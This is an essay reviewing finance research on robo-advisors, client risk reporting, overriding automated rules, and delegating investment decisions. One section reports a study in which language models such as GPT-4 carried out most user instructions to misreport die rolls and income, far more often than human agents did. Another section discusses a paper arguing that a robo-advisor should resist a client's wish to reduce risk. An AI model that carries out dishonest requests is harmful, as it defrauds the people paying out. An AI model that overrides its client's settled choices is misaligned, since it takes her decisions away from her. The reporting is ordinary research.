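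Take a client with a true gamma of 4, for whom the right portfolio holds 50% in stocks, and give her a β of 5. One month the market does 10 percentage points worse than expected. If she reports every month, the average surprise is −0.10, and her reported gamma is 4 × exp(0.5), or about 6.6. In the simplest version of the portfolio rule, the stock share is proportional to 1/γ, so it drops to about 30%. If she reports once a year and the other 11 months turn out as expected, the average surprise is only −0.10/12. Her reported gamma is then about 4.2, and the stock share drops to about 48%. (The 1/γ rule is exact only for an investor who looks one period ahead. Over a longer horizon it is an approximation.)

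The monthly reporter's mistake looks far worse but ends sooner. If the next month is normal, she reports a gamma of 4 again and returns to 50% in stocks. Averaged over the year, both clients hold about 48% in stocks, but the monthly reporter sold a fifth of her portfolio right after a fall and bought it back a month later, missing any rebound in between. Waiting mainly helps in an ordinary year with many surprises, because good and bad months largely cancel before the client reports.

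Capponi and colleagues say that the formula captures loss aversion, since a bad month raises reported gamma more than an equally good month lowers it. Under the simple rule, however, the good month changes the portfolio more. A month 10 points better than expected would raise this client's stock share from 50% to 82%, while an equally bad month would cut it to 30%. In the model, overexcitement after a boom is therefore at least as much of a problem as panic after a crash.

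Waiting longer between reports can also cause error. If Ruth loses her job in February and reports it only in December, the robo-advisor uses an outdated figure for ten months. Capponi and colleagues measure the combined error as the average percentage gap between the risk tolerance (1/γ) the robo-advisor uses and the client's true risk tolerance. They prove that exactly one reporting interval minimizes their approximation of this error for a client who is swayed by returns and whose circumstances sometimes change.

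The table applies their approximate formula to the market in their charts, where stocks have a volatility of 20% a year and the client has a 5% chance each month of a sizable personal change.

| Client's sensitivity to returns | Reports monthly | Every 3 months | Every 5 months | Yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 9% | 8% | 9% | 16% |
| β = 5 | 23% | 15% | 14% | 19% |

The best interval between reports is about three months for the less biased client and five for the more biased one. It is longer when markets are more volatile and shorter when personal circumstances change more often. A client with no bias should report continuously, while a biased client whose circumstances never change should report once, at the start. Even a little bias makes monthly reports too frequent, since with these figures it is better to wait longer than a month whenever β is above about 0.55.

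Capponi and colleagues chose the value of β for their charts rather than estimating it from robo-advisors' clients, so the intervals are illustrations. They suggest estimating it from brokerage records of how people change their holdings after good and bad markets. Clients in the model report on a fixed schedule, but real clients can usually log in and change their answers at any time. Capponi and colleagues expect people to do this mostly after extreme returns, which would make the bias worse than in the model.

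### Whether to follow a frightened client

Capponi and colleagues argue in the same paper that a robo-advisor should resist a client who wants less risk in a recession. Stocks have historically offered more return per unit of risk in recessions than in good times. In the paper's figures, stocks return 6.6 points a year above the safe rate in expansions, with a volatility of 15.5%, and 13.7 points in recessions, with a volatility of 17.3%. A client who cuts her stocks in every recession therefore misses some of their highest returns.

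They simulated ten years for a client with 60% in stocks during expansions and compared three policies for recessions:

| Stocks held in recessions | Average total return over ten years | Loss exceeded in 1 simulation out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 42% (cut) | 74% | 11.7% |
| 60% (held) | 88% | 11.8% |
| 78% (raised) | 104% | 13.4% |

Cutting stocks lowered the return by 14 points and barely reduced the worst losses. Raising them earned more, but a client in a recession would probably see it as reckless, and it improved the return per unit of risk by less than cutting them would have reduced it. Capponi and colleagues recommend the middle policy of keeping the mix fixed and showing the client figures like these to persuade her.

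The simulation makes this look easier than it is. The robo-advisor always knows whether the economy is in recession, and the market doesn't crash when a recession begins. Capponi and colleagues mention both simplifications, and they think a crash then would strengthen their case, because a client who cut her stocks after the crash would be selling low.

The harder objection is that resisting the client's wish to sell overrules her. In their own model, a client's true risk aversion rises in recessions, so part of that wish is a preference, not a mistake. A higher return doesn't justify overruling a client who has become less willing to take the risk needed to earn it, perhaps because she now fears losing her job.

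By the simple rule from the first section, w = μ/(γσ²), the better returns in a recession should make a client with a constant gamma hold about 67% more stocks. For her to want 42% in stocks instead of 60%, her gamma would have to rise about 2.4 times. That is possible for someone whose income is at risk, but it is a large jump for someone whose circumstances haven't changed. She may instead not believe that stocks now offer more, which is a factual disagreement that evidence could settle.

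This suggests that a robo-advisor has little reason to resist a client whose finances have changed, but good reason to slow down one whose finances haven't, ask her why and show her the figures. Refusing her outright is harder to justify, because no one can observe her true gamma and the firm may earn more when she stays invested.

### Limits on changing the score

Robo-advisors mostly discourage risk-score changes rather than forbid them. Wealthfront's blog post said that its software allowed one change per month, and that the firm encouraged clients who attempted more than three in a year to try another manager. Capponi and colleagues cite this rule as support for their result, but it may no longer apply. In its current instructions, *How do I change my risk level for my Automated Investing Account?*, Wealthfront tells clients to click a plus or minus button and mentions no limit on how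 often they can do so. It still advises against frequent changes.

Other providers have different rules for changing risk levels. Schwab recommends that clients keep their current plan if their goals haven't changed, but lets them retake the questionnaire online and adjust their answers, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. In *Changing Your Risk Level*, the US investing app Stash tells customers to update their level only when their finances have really changed, and not out of optimism, fear or curiosity. The finance app Revolut is stricter. It lets customers switch portfolios once a month, and only to one with less risk than the portfolio it recommended, according to *Change my portfolio and risk level in Robo-Advisor account*.

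Revolut's rule stops a customer from taking on extra risk in a boom but lets her cut risk in a crash. This makes sense as protection against unsuitable risk, but it doesn't stop customers from cutting risk out of bias in a crash. A limit of one change a month is also loose by the model's standards, since a client with a β of 5 does worse reporting monthly than at any other interval in the table. A waiting period of a few months, with an exception for a change in income or family circumstances, would be closer to what Capponi and colleagues recommend.

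### Goals for AI agents

People can give AI agents goals in many forms, and the form affects what they ask for. The best evidence is about dishonesty, not investing. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people in the US report the results of ten die rolls for money. Participants earned one cent per point reported, so someone who reported ten sixes earned 60 cents whatever the die showed.

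In one experiment, 597 participants either reported die rolls themselves or had a simple program report them. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each possible roll, such as "if it's a 2, report a 2". Others chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always six. The rest set a dial with seven positions between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

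| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote rules | About 75% |
| Chose examples | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were nearly the same. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions let people profit from cheating without spelling it out. For example, a person can turn a dial toward profit instead of writing "report a six when I roll a one".

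The 15% who were honest are close to what chance would produce, since only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest and a person turning it at random would have landed there about 14% of the time. But random choice would also have put only 14% at "maximize profit", and the real share was much higher. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where several of the researchers work, more than 84% of those using the dial asked for some dishonesty, and between a third and a half of them chose "maximize profit". The main results also held when the researchers measured how far the reported numbers exceeded the actual rolls.

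People instructing language models in ordinary sentences behaved about as they did when writing rules. In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for a person and for a language model, and about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating. People asked the model to cheat no more often than they asked the person. But human agents carried out 42% of the requests to cheat fully, although they were paid to comply, while OpenAI's GPT-4 carried out 93%. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%.

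A human agent can act as a check on a bad goal, but these models mostly did not. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instruction worked best, while general reminders about fairness did much less for three of the four models tested. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date, and current ones may refuse more often. The stakes were also very small. But the finding about people doesn't depend on the model, because the rules, examples and dial controlled simple programs.

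The experiments match the definition of moved bias unusually well. People were almost entirely honest when they made the reports themselves, but dishonesty appeared in their instructions when they delegated the reporting. Whether fear and greed enter investors' instructions in the same way is untested, but a customer who would hesitate to put half her savings into one stock might find it easier to tell an agent to "be aggressive" and let it decide what that means.

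### A goal in writing

Institutions such as pension funds have long written down their goals to try to protect them from passing moods. An investment policy statement sets out a fund's purpose, what it may hold and how much risk it may take. *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes a system of 44 AI agents that works under such a statement. Some agents each forecast returns for one type of asset, and 21 build competing portfolios. The agents then criticize and vote on one another's proposals. A final agent combines the results and writes a memo for the investment committee.

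People control only the statement and the decision to approve. In the example that Ang and colleagues give, the statement lists 18 types of asset and sets a target return of 3 to 4 points above inflation. Volatility should be between 8% and 12% a year, and the portfolio should never fall more than 25% below its peak. It must also stay within a set margin of a standard mix of 60% stocks and 40% bonds. The list of assets and the margin are hard limits that no agent may break. The others are soft targets, which the agents may miss if they explain why.

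In a run in March 2026, the system missed two targets. Its portfolio had an expected volatility of 7.5%, below the band, because the agents judged that the economy was late in its cycle. The portfolio's worst loss between 1996 and 2026 would have been 25.6%, slightly more than the target allowed. The design leaves both misses for the committee to discuss. Ang and colleagues think this is closer to how committees use such statements than a rigid rule would be.

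A written policy guards against one of the problems in Capponi's model, because a committee that rewrites its goals every few years can't pass on last month's fear. But it makes the wording matter more. CFA Institute's *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (2026), a critical blog post that shares the paper's title, warns that if the system misreads the policy statement, every later agent may optimize against the wrong assumptions. Suppose an agent read "3 to 4 points above inflation" as a total return of 3% to 4%. The agents building portfolios would aim too low, and the reviewing agents would approve the portfolios because they would be checking against the same figure.

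The post is one author's opinion and draws on research about other multi-agent systems, not on a failure of this one. How far a misreading would spread depends on whether each agent reads the statement itself or relies on another's summary. Ang and colleagues run all calculations in ordinary code, which protects a figure like the 25% loss limit once someone has entered it correctly. But the code can't check whether 25% was a sensible limit. A committee that chose the figure just after a crash may have set it too low, and 44 agents will then work within it. Bias can also enter through the soft targets, because the same committee decides each time whether a miss is acceptable, and it may be more forgiving of extra risk after a good year.

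## Do people override the system when they are losing money?

A client who has set a sensible goal can still undo it when the market falls. In the UK experiment, people strayed further from the software's portfolio after a bad week, but each had only £50 at stake. Records of real accounts show that many people ignore the system's advice when prices fall, but few rush to sell.

### Alerts that investors ignored

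The most detailed evidence comes from France, where a large asset manager runs savings plans for employees. Employers pay part of their staff's yearly compensation into the plan, and each employee divides the money among the funds on offer. The money is locked in for five years or until retirement, with a few exceptions, but employees can switch funds at any time without a fee. In August 2017 the firm added a robo-advisor, which proposes a mix of the available funds and puts it in place if the employee accepts.

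After that, the robo-advisor trades only with the employee's consent. When her portfolio drifts too far from its target mix, the software emails her, and she has to log in and accept the trades that would restore it. If she ignores the email, she isn't strictly overriding the system, but she still blocks the trades.

*Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2026) follows these accounts from January 2016 to June 2021. By November 2018, about 190,000 employees had started signing up for the robo-advisor, but only 14,635 had finished. The study compares those who finished with a random sample of 20,000 who started and then declined. Because the researchers knew how the algorithm worked, they could also calculate when each person who declined would have received an alert.

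After people signed up, their returns rose by 2.6 percentage points a year relative to those of people who declined, a large gain given the sample's average return of 3%. Part of the gain came from holding more stocks. To isolate the effect of rebalancing, Bianchi and Brière compared those who signed up with only the 1,295 people who had declined but whose stock share was already within 5 points of the recommended one. The gain was then 1.2 points, so rebalancing accounts for nearly half of the total. The 2.6-point gain also depends on how markets moved in those years. It shrank to between 0.5 and 1 point when the researchers assumed that the expected return for each type of risk stays constant over time.

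Users received an alert in 8.6% of months. In ordinary markets, they rebalanced after 48% of the alerts. In the bear markets of October to December 2018 and February to March 2020, they rebalanced after only 22.5%. After a fall in stocks, following an alert generally means buying more of them.

This was inaction, not panic selling. When users did rebalance, they followed the software's proposal about 85% of the time, and no less often in bear markets. If many had panicked, we would expect more users to log in and sell against its advice.

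### Why ignoring alerts cost so little

Bianchi and Brière calculated what users would have earned if the robo-advisor had rebalanced immediately after every alert. Their manuscript gives two figures for the average cost of leaving the choice to users: 0.025% a year in the introduction and 0.054% in the main analysis. The higher figure fits their other results better. Between September 2017 and June 2021, automatic rebalancing would have returned 12.85% in total, compared with the 12.61% users earned, a gap of a little under 0.06% a year. Brière's slides, on the website of CEPAR, an Australian research center on population aging, list the cost as 0.05% a year. Even at 0.054%, the median saver, with about €12,900 in the plan, lost only €7 a year.

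The cost is small partly because each ignored alert loses the investor little money. Her loss is the gap between her actual and target stock share, multiplied by how much stocks then beat her other assets. The gap averaged 6.2 points when an alert went out, so if stocks beat everything else by 10% in the next month, she would earn about 0.6% less by ignoring it. But only about a quarter of users ignored an alert in a bear market that they would have followed in an ordinary one, so the extra inaction would cost an average of about 0.16% per alert. Bear markets also made up only 5 of the 46 months.

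The average is also small because gains and losses from ignoring alerts offset each other. Someone who ignored an alert at the end of February 2020 avoided buying stocks just before they fell further in March. Automatic rebalancing would have earned the unluckiest 1% of users at least 4.1 points a year more, and the unluckiest 5% at least 2.9 points more, but the luckiest 1% would have earned at least 8.7 points less.

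Ignoring an alert could cost people more if they hold more in stocks. The average account in the study held only 22% in stocks. If stocks fall by 30% and nothing else moves, such an account drifts about 5.5 points below its target, while one with 60% in stocks drifts nearly 9 points. Suppose Ruth's $85,000 robo-advisor account, with 60% in stocks, went through such a fall, and she ignored an alert and missed a 30% rebound. That would cost her about $1,800, compared with about €200 for the median French saver.

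The loss from ignoring alerts could also be higher for those who gain most from rebalancing. *Can Robot-Advising Reduce Inequalities?* (Bianchi and Brière, 2026) used the same data to compare typical poorer and richer savers, with €845 and €16,800 in their accounts. Rebalancing added about 2.1 percentage points a year to the poorer savers' returns and only 0.6 to the richer savers'. It also added more for younger savers. Poorer and younger savers therefore have the most to lose, in percentage terms, by ignoring alerts, although 2.1% of €845 is only about €18 a year. Age, sex and wealth had little to do with who responded to alerts, and market conditions mattered much more.

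Both falls in the study reversed within months, so the results are weak evidence of how people would behave in a decline that lasted years. The savers also couldn't easily withdraw their money, so the study can't show how many would have taken it out if it had been easier. In a 2025 Toulouse School of Economics interview, *Do robots make us better investors?*, Bianchi argues for letting people keep control because it costs little and may help them learn. But he warns that alerts work less well in downturns, "when disciplined rebalancing matters most".

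### The 2020 crash

Inertia also affected people who invested without a robo-advisor. *Judge me on my losers* (Liu, Yang and Wen, 2023) studied an online platform where clients could both invest by themselves and use a robo-advisor. It compared the returns of robo-advisor users with those of non-users who had been similar before the crash. Robo-advisor users lost significantly less in the crash because the software moved their money into less risky funds, while people investing by themselves left their portfolios alone. In normal markets, the two groups earned about the same.

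The advantage came from the money that the software managed. Delegating that money didn't make users better at managing the money they kept under their own control. Younger and less experienced investors gained the most, according to Star Tribune's *When markets turn down, why robots beat humans at picking stocks*.

This software cut risk in a crash, whereas the French one proposes buying more stocks. Cutting risk limits losses but also gains in a rebound, so smaller losses during the crash don't show which rule was better for clients in the long run.

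*Good old lockdown*, an undated working paper by Boulu-Reshef and Jones, covers 15,191 clients of France's leading robo-advisor. This service is closer to full delegation because it does all the trading, and clients can only deposit money, withdraw it or change their risk level. In March 2020, withdrawals nearly doubled, from 74 to 141, the highest monthly number between January 2018 and October 2021. They fell to 66 in April.

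We would expect a spike like this one if panic moves from single stocks to the whole account, but it was very small. The firm had between 10,000 and 15,000 clients at the time, so only about 1% withdrew anything. The records also don't show whether those clients used to sell in a panic when they invested by themselves.

Far more clients added money, and the number of one-off deposits rose by half in March 2020, to 3,785. Boulu-Reshef and Jones tracked fixed groups of clients who had joined before the crash, to rule out the effect of new clients joining. These groups made one-off deposits more often and in larger amounts while prices were low. But the longest-standing clients became less likely to make their scheduled monthly deposits, and those deposits shrank. In a smaller group of newer clients, the crash had no clear effect on monthly deposits.

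These clients still tried to time the market, but with their deposits. The French government was also supporting incomes, and lockdown left people with less to spend money on, so they may have had more spare cash than in most crashes. Boulu-Reshef and Jones excluded withdrawals from their statistical analysis because they were rare, and did not examine changes of risk level, which another paper covers. Their main results therefore leave out the two actions most like a panic sale.

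### The tariff sell-off of April 2025

The evidence from April 2025 is newer but more limited, because it consists mainly of totals that firms gave to the press. After President Donald Trump announced new tariffs on April 2, the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell more than 12% in four trading days. S&P Global Market Intelligence (2025) calculated that small investors sold a net $7.48 billion of shares in the first week of April and bought a net $7.32 billion over the following three weeks. The buyers and sellers may have been different people, but anyone who did both probably sold low and bought back higher.

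Most Vanguard investors did not trade when tariffs sank the stock market in April 2025. Only 8.4% of its self-directed clients traded between April 3 and 9 (de Visé, 2025, *Tariffs tanked the stock market. Did investors panic and sell?*). That figure includes buyers, so the share who panicked was lower still. As of mid-April, about 97% of Vanguard's account-holders had not made any trades (Indianapolis Business Journal, *While tariffs roil Wall Street, individual investors stay in stocks*). Panic selling is expensive, but most investors don't do it even without software to stop them.

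Some people abandoned products designed to make these decisions for them. Hannon (2025), in *PANIC SELLING ON WALL STREET*, reported that savers in US workplace retirement plans moved large sums out of target-date funds and stock funds into safer ones. A target-date fund adjusts its own mix of investments as retirement approaches, so a saver who leaves one in a crash is overriding decisions she had delegated.

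Other investors bought stocks during the crash. Wealthfront said deposits into Nvidia stock rose nearly 400% on April 3 and deposits into Amazon and Apple rose more than 500%, according to Fortune (2025). Wealthfront offers single stocks as well as automated portfolios, and the figures don't show how many of these buyers had both. Those who did could leave the automated portfolio untouched and still react to the crash in another account, as Ruth could with the $15,000 she kept back.

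### Traders who would not take a loss

People can also abandon a plan by refusing to sell. Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, studied 187,521 clients of an online brokerage between June 2013 and August 2015. They were short-term traders, very different from the French savers. They bet mostly on exchange rates and held the median position for 3.6 hours. Most borrowed heavily, and the median position was 100 times the trader's own stake.

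The brokerage made traders set two limits whenever they opened a position. One closed the position if the loss reached a certain size, and the other closed it if the gain did. Both took effect automatically, but traders could override them by moving them or closing the position first. The brokerage recorded every change.

The most common plan was to cut losses early and let gains run, with 46% of traders usually setting the loss limit closer to the purchase price than the gain limit. Another 32% usually did the opposite, and 22% usually set the limits at equal distances, the brokerage's default.

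Many traders then did the opposite of what they had planned. The most common response to a losing position was to move the loss limit further away, for example from 10% to 15%. The most common response to a profitable one was to close it by hand before it reached the gain limit. The median position opened with a gain limit 3.9 percentage points further away than the loss limit, measured against the trader's own money. By the time it closed, the loss limit was 5.5 points further away than the gain limit.

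Fewer than 40% of positions closed at a loss, but those losses were much larger than the gains. This pattern is the disposition effect, and it appeared here when traders overrode automatic limits that would have sold many of the losing positions sooner.

### Binding and non-binding plans

Traders might have had good reasons to change their minds, such as new information. To rule this out, Heimer and colleagues ran experiments with simple, fair bets. In the main experiment, in July 2021, 295 people could bet 50 cents at a time on a 50–50 chance of doubling it or losing it. One group could bet once. Another could bet up to 26 times and stop whenever they liked. A third could also bet up to 26 times but first had to choose the total gain and the total loss at which they would have to stop.

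About 95% of people with binding limits started betting, compared with 82% of those who could stop whenever they liked. The share was at least 20 points lower among people who could bet only once. More people started betting when limits were binding, which suggests that some knew they would not keep to a plan otherwise.

Of the people who set binding limits and started betting, 84% planned to stop sooner after losses than after gains. On average, they planned to stop after losing $4.20 or winning $7.99. Among people without binding limits, by contrast, those who lost their first bet were about 19 to 27 percentage points more likely than those who won it to still be betting over the next few rounds.

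A simple example with two $10 bets shows why the plan is attractive:

| Plan | Win $20 | Win $10 | Break even | Lose $10 | Lose $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make both bets | 25% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Stop after a loss | 25% | 0% | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Stop after a win | 0% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 25% |

All three plans have an average result of zero. Stopping after a loss keeps the chance of winning $20 but halves the most a person can lose. People tend to give too much weight to small chances of a large win, which makes this plan look better than a single bet.

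After the first bet, that attraction fades because the remaining bet is an ordinary 50–50 gamble. Heimer and colleagues explain what happens next with prospect theory, a model in which people are cautious when ahead and willing to gamble when behind. Someone who has won $10 stops, while someone who has lost $10 bets again to win it back. Both end up following the last plan in the table, which few people would have chosen at the start.

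Heimer and colleagues then tested what happens when limits aren't binding, as at the brokerage. They had 149 people set limits before learning whether those limits would be binding. People with non-binding limits were just as willing to start betting as people with binding ones, but 80.7% of those who reached a non-binding limit went on betting. The researchers call this an "illusion of commitment". The figure is imprecise because it comes from only some of the 149 participants, but it is consistent with the brokerage records.

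Because the bets were fair, breaking the plan didn't cost people money on average. It replaced many small losses and a few large gains with many small gains and a few large losses. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether keeping the plan or breaking it better reflects what people want. To find out, the researchers asked another 160 people, after their first bet, to set limits on their total gains and losses. On average, people still set gain limits nearly three times as large as their loss limits, which suggests that the original plan was closer to what they wanted.

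This is a reasonable argument for the plan, but it doesn't prove the plan was wise. The researchers explain that the plan appeals to people partly because they overweight small chances of a large win. Someone who judged the odds correctly and disliked risk would not bet at all.

### What this means for a right to override

A loss limit that a client can change protects her less than she probably expects. A Scalable Capital client might agree to hold more stocks because a 15% limit makes her feel safe, then raise the limit to 20% as her losses approach it. She would still hold the extra stocks, but without the limit that led her to accept them. The same could happen with a limit that a customer writes into an AI agent's instructions, which she can change with one sentence.

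Heimer and colleagues see the same danger in an EU rule that requires investment firms to notify clients when their portfolio has fallen 10% since the start of the quarter. They expect most clients to ignore the warning or even take more risk, and worry that knowing it will come could encourage people to buy riskier investments in the first place. They did not test this, and the brokerage clients they studied are a poor guide to how long-term savers would respond.

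Overriding a rule can also help if the rule was not sensible. An investor who told her software to sell an index fund after a 10% fall would have sold in April 2025, just before the S&P 500 rose by nearly 12% in the rest of the month. She would have done better by removing the limit in time. But a currency trader using borrowed money could lose the whole account by removing the same limit.

Default execution would have rebalanced the French savers' portfolios when they did nothing in bear markets. But it protects much less against people who are watching closely and want to intervene. The brokerage's limits also took effect automatically, and traders still moved them.

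## How do people choose a system, and when do they drop it?

Moving a loss limit changes one trade but leaves the system in place. Investors also choose which system to use and when to drop it, and they can make systematic errors in both choices. The best evidence on dropping a system predates AI agents and comes from investors who held both stocks they had picked themselves and funds run by professional managers.

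### Losing stocks and losing funds

In *Looking for Someone to Blame* (2016), Chang, Solomon and Westerfield studied about 129,000 accounts at a large US discount brokerage from January 1991 to November 1996. For each month an investor sold something, they checked which of her holdings were worth more than she had paid and which she sold. The figures below come from their 2013 working paper of the same title.

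| | Chance of selling a holding at a loss | Chance of selling a holding at a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks, all investors | 21.7% | 25.6% |
| Stock funds, all investors | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| Stocks, investors holding both that month | 18.9% | 20.5% |
| Stock funds, investors holding both that month | 23.2% | 18.4% |

Investors sold winning stocks and winning funds at similar rates, but they held on to losing stocks and sold losing funds. Investors who owned both at once showed the same pattern, so the explanation can't be that different kinds of people buy stocks and funds. Taxes don't explain it either, since selling at a loss can cut a tax bill on either.

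Index funds, whose managers only copy an index, fell between stocks and actively managed funds. Investors were almost as likely to sell an index fund at a gain as at a loss, with a difference of about a third of a percentage point. This result is less certain because few people in the sample owned index funds. It differs from the pattern for actively managed funds but is not statistically distinguishable from the pattern for stocks.

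Chang and colleagues looked at 24 types of asset, including warrants and bond funds. Investors showed a clear disposition effect in four, all of which they had to pick themselves, and a clear reverse effect in seven, five of which professionals actively managed. The link with delegation held after the researchers accounted for an asset's volatility, how long people kept it and how much of their money was in it.

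### Someone to blame

Chang and colleagues explain both patterns with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two conflicting beliefs. Suppose Ruth buys a stock at $50 and it falls to $35. She believes she had a good reason to buy it, but she can see that it lost money. People resist admitting they were wrong, so it is easier for her to tell herself that the fall is temporary. She can only do that while she keeps the stock, because selling makes the loss final.

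If a fund manager picked the stocks, Ruth can also avoid admitting a mistake of her own by blaming the manager and selling. Keeping the fund would even be uncomfortable, since she would have to justify to herself still paying someone she thinks is bad at the job. The manager of an index fund is harder to blame because they make no bets.

If this explanation is right, anything that increases the discomfort should make people hold losing stocks longer but sell losing funds faster. To test this, the researchers had 520 undergraduates at the University of Southern California trade for 12 weeks in early 2012. Each student started with an imaginary $100,000 and could trade either 30 large US stocks or 30 highly rated, actively managed funds at real closing prices. Their returns counted for 5% of their course grade.

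Every student had to give a reason for each trade. The website reminded some of them, chosen at random, of their reason for buying whenever they looked at their holdings or went to sell. For some students in the fund group, it also replaced "buy" and "sell" with "hire" and "fire", described results as the fund manager's, and linked to the manager's biography.

| Group | Chance of selling a gain minus chance of selling a loss |
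|---|---|
| Stocks, no reminder | −3.5 points |
| Stocks, reminder | +12.2 points |
| Funds, no reminder | −4.8 points |
| Funds, reminder | −25.9 points |
| Funds, ordinary wording | −5.9 points |
| Funds, "hire" and "fire" wording | −27.0 points |

The reminder strengthened the disposition effect in stocks and the reverse effect in funds. The new wording strengthened the reverse effect about as much as the reminder did. Each change was significant at the 5% level, which is moderate evidence. The fund students who saw no reminder, or the ordinary wording, showed only a small reverse effect that could have been chance.

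The main rival explanation is that investors learn about a manager's skill from a fund's loss, so selling may be a sensible response. But the reminder gave students no new information, and learning doesn't explain why the same reminder had opposite effects on stocks and funds. Students who saw the reminder or the "fire" wording also didn't report learning more about managers' skill than the others did. The wording test rules out learning less firmly, because students could have learned something new from the biographies.

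Other evidence fits the blame account less well. Aspara and Hoffmann (2015) reversed the disposition effect in three experiments by shifting people's sense of responsibility. One way was to have people attribute their gains to outside factors and their losses to their own faults. If people hold losing stocks to avoid blaming themselves, making the losses feel like their own fault should have made them hold on longer. Responsibility affects what people sell, but it is still unclear how.

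It is also unclear whether selling losing funds is a mistake. Holding losing stocks is costly because they tend to keep doing badly for a while. Chang and colleagues note that mutual fund returns persist much less, so selling losing funds probably doesn't raise returns. Selling can also cost money through fees, or through a missed recovery if the investor moves into cash.

### Which case an AI agent resembles

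A robo-advisor that holds index funds by a fixed rule resembles the index fund, since nobody is making bets that a client could resent. An AI agent that picks stocks looks more like an active manager, because it makes its own choices and can explain them, which gives its user something to blame. If users see it that way, we expect them to stop using it after losses.

But the user of an agent does more than the client of a fund manager. She chooses the language model and writes the instructions, and Robinhood tells its customers that all investment decisions are theirs. If she thinks of the trades as her own, she may hold on to the agent's losing stocks, or keep a bad agent because dropping it would mean admitting that her instructions were poor. Small design choices could matter, since a change of wording moved the students' behavior by 21 points. An app that gives its agent a name and a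 performance record might encourage users to fire it, while one that keeps showing the user her original prompt might discourage this if she sees the prompt as the cause of the trades.

Nobody seems to have repeated the test by Chang and colleagues with AI agents. Until someone does, predictions about agents rest on evidence about human managers. *Who Leads the Trade?*, a preprint on responsibility and regret when people trade with an algorithm, examines a closely related question.

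### Paying to avoid a coin toss

People may delegate decisions just to have someone to blame. In *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* (2026), Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer tested this with 589 people in the UK between September 2022 and February 2023. Participants chose among gambles for real money and could pay 10 pence or £1, depending on their group, to copy the choice of one of five earlier participants. They paid the fee only if the computer drew that round for payment.

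In the simplest task, people chose between two gambles that paid the same amounts, but one paid more on heads and the other more on tails. No expert could help with this choice, yet 44% to 55% of people, depending on the group, paid to delegate it. In the hardest task, dividing money among six gambles, the rate was about 11 percentage points higher.

Perhaps people delegated to save effort. Freer and colleagues tested this in August 2025 with a second experiment, in which 200 people had to make each choice themselves before they could delegate it. Delegation fell by only about 7 points, a marginally significant drop.

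The researchers attribute the delegation of trivial choices to blame shifting, a term they use broadly for any wish to avoid making a decision. Their evidence comes more from ruling out other motives than from detecting this one, though people who scored higher on a survey question about blame shifting did delegate more often. Offering a short list of candidates may also have encouraged delegation, and Freer and colleagues suspect this is partly why their delegation rates were higher than in earlier experiments.

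### Picking last year's winner

Freer and colleagues also varied what people knew about the five candidates. Some groups saw a rating of each candidate's past decisions, some saw each candidate's earnings, and some saw both. Earnings depended heavily on luck, and the researchers picked the candidates so that the two highest earners were poor decision-makers.

| Information shown | Who the delegators picked |
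|---|---|
| Earnings, no quality rating | Over 90% picked a high earner with poor decisions |
| Quality rating, no earnings | Over 90% picked a good decision-maker |
| Both | About half picked each kind |

So people can recognize quality when someone measures it for them, but about half ignored it once they also saw past earnings. Raising the fee from 10 pence to £1 cut delegation by about 17 points when people saw no earnings, but made little difference when they did. Freer and colleagues think the wide range of earnings, from £2.50 to £8.50, made a £1 fee look small, even though the typical gain from better decisions was only around 10 pence.

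Outside the laboratory, copy trading platforms such as eToro similarly let customers choose another investor and copy that person's trades automatically. Freer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2020), in which about 35% of participants delegated to one of their peers. Copying led people to take more risk because the investors at the top of the earnings ranking were mostly those who had gambled and won.

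Suppose 100 cautious traders have yearly returns with a standard deviation of about 10 points, 100 bold traders have returns with a standard deviation of 30, and none of them has any skill. On average, the best cautious trader will be up about 25% and the best bold trader about 75%. Anyone who copies the leader will almost certainly be copying a bold trader, and can expect to earn nothing while taking three times the risk of copying a cautious one. A ranking of AI agents by recent returns would have the same problem.

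### Trust in a person and trust in a program

Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues (2020), in *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, studied who people are willing to delegate to. In early 2019, 550 people from the Swedish general population made 25 investment decisions each. They could then replace their own decisions with those of an algorithm or a finance professional, depending on their group.

| Agent | Share who delegated | Effect of more trust in the agent |
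|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 37.9% | +17.4 points |
| Professional paid the same as the client | 25.9% | +12.1 points |
| Professional paid a flat fee | 16.9% | +6.8 points |

The last column shows how much the chance of delegating rose when trust was one standard deviation higher. People were most willing to delegate to the algorithm. Trust also appeared to matter most for that choice, but the three trust effects did not differ statistically significantly.

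Blame shifting mattered less than trust. Across all three groups, people one standard deviation more inclined to blame others were 4.5 points more likely to delegate. The estimates were similar for the algorithm (5.3 points, not significant) and the flat-fee professional (5.7 points, significant). With about 180 people in each group, the experiment can't show whether people blame the two differently.

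Those who delegated also asked for more risk than they thought they had taken themselves. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the risk of their own decisions at 2.58 on average and asked the agent for 2.84. The increase may be a benefit of delegation if they had been too timid, or a new error if delegating made the risk feel like someone else's.

### Algorithm aversion

The Swedish result seems to contradict a well-known finding. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran experiments in which people could tie their pay to an algorithm's forecasts or to a human's, such as forecasts of how well business students would do. People who had watched the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

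In 2018, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. Even a very small adjustment was enough, which suggests that people wanted some control rather than a lot of it.

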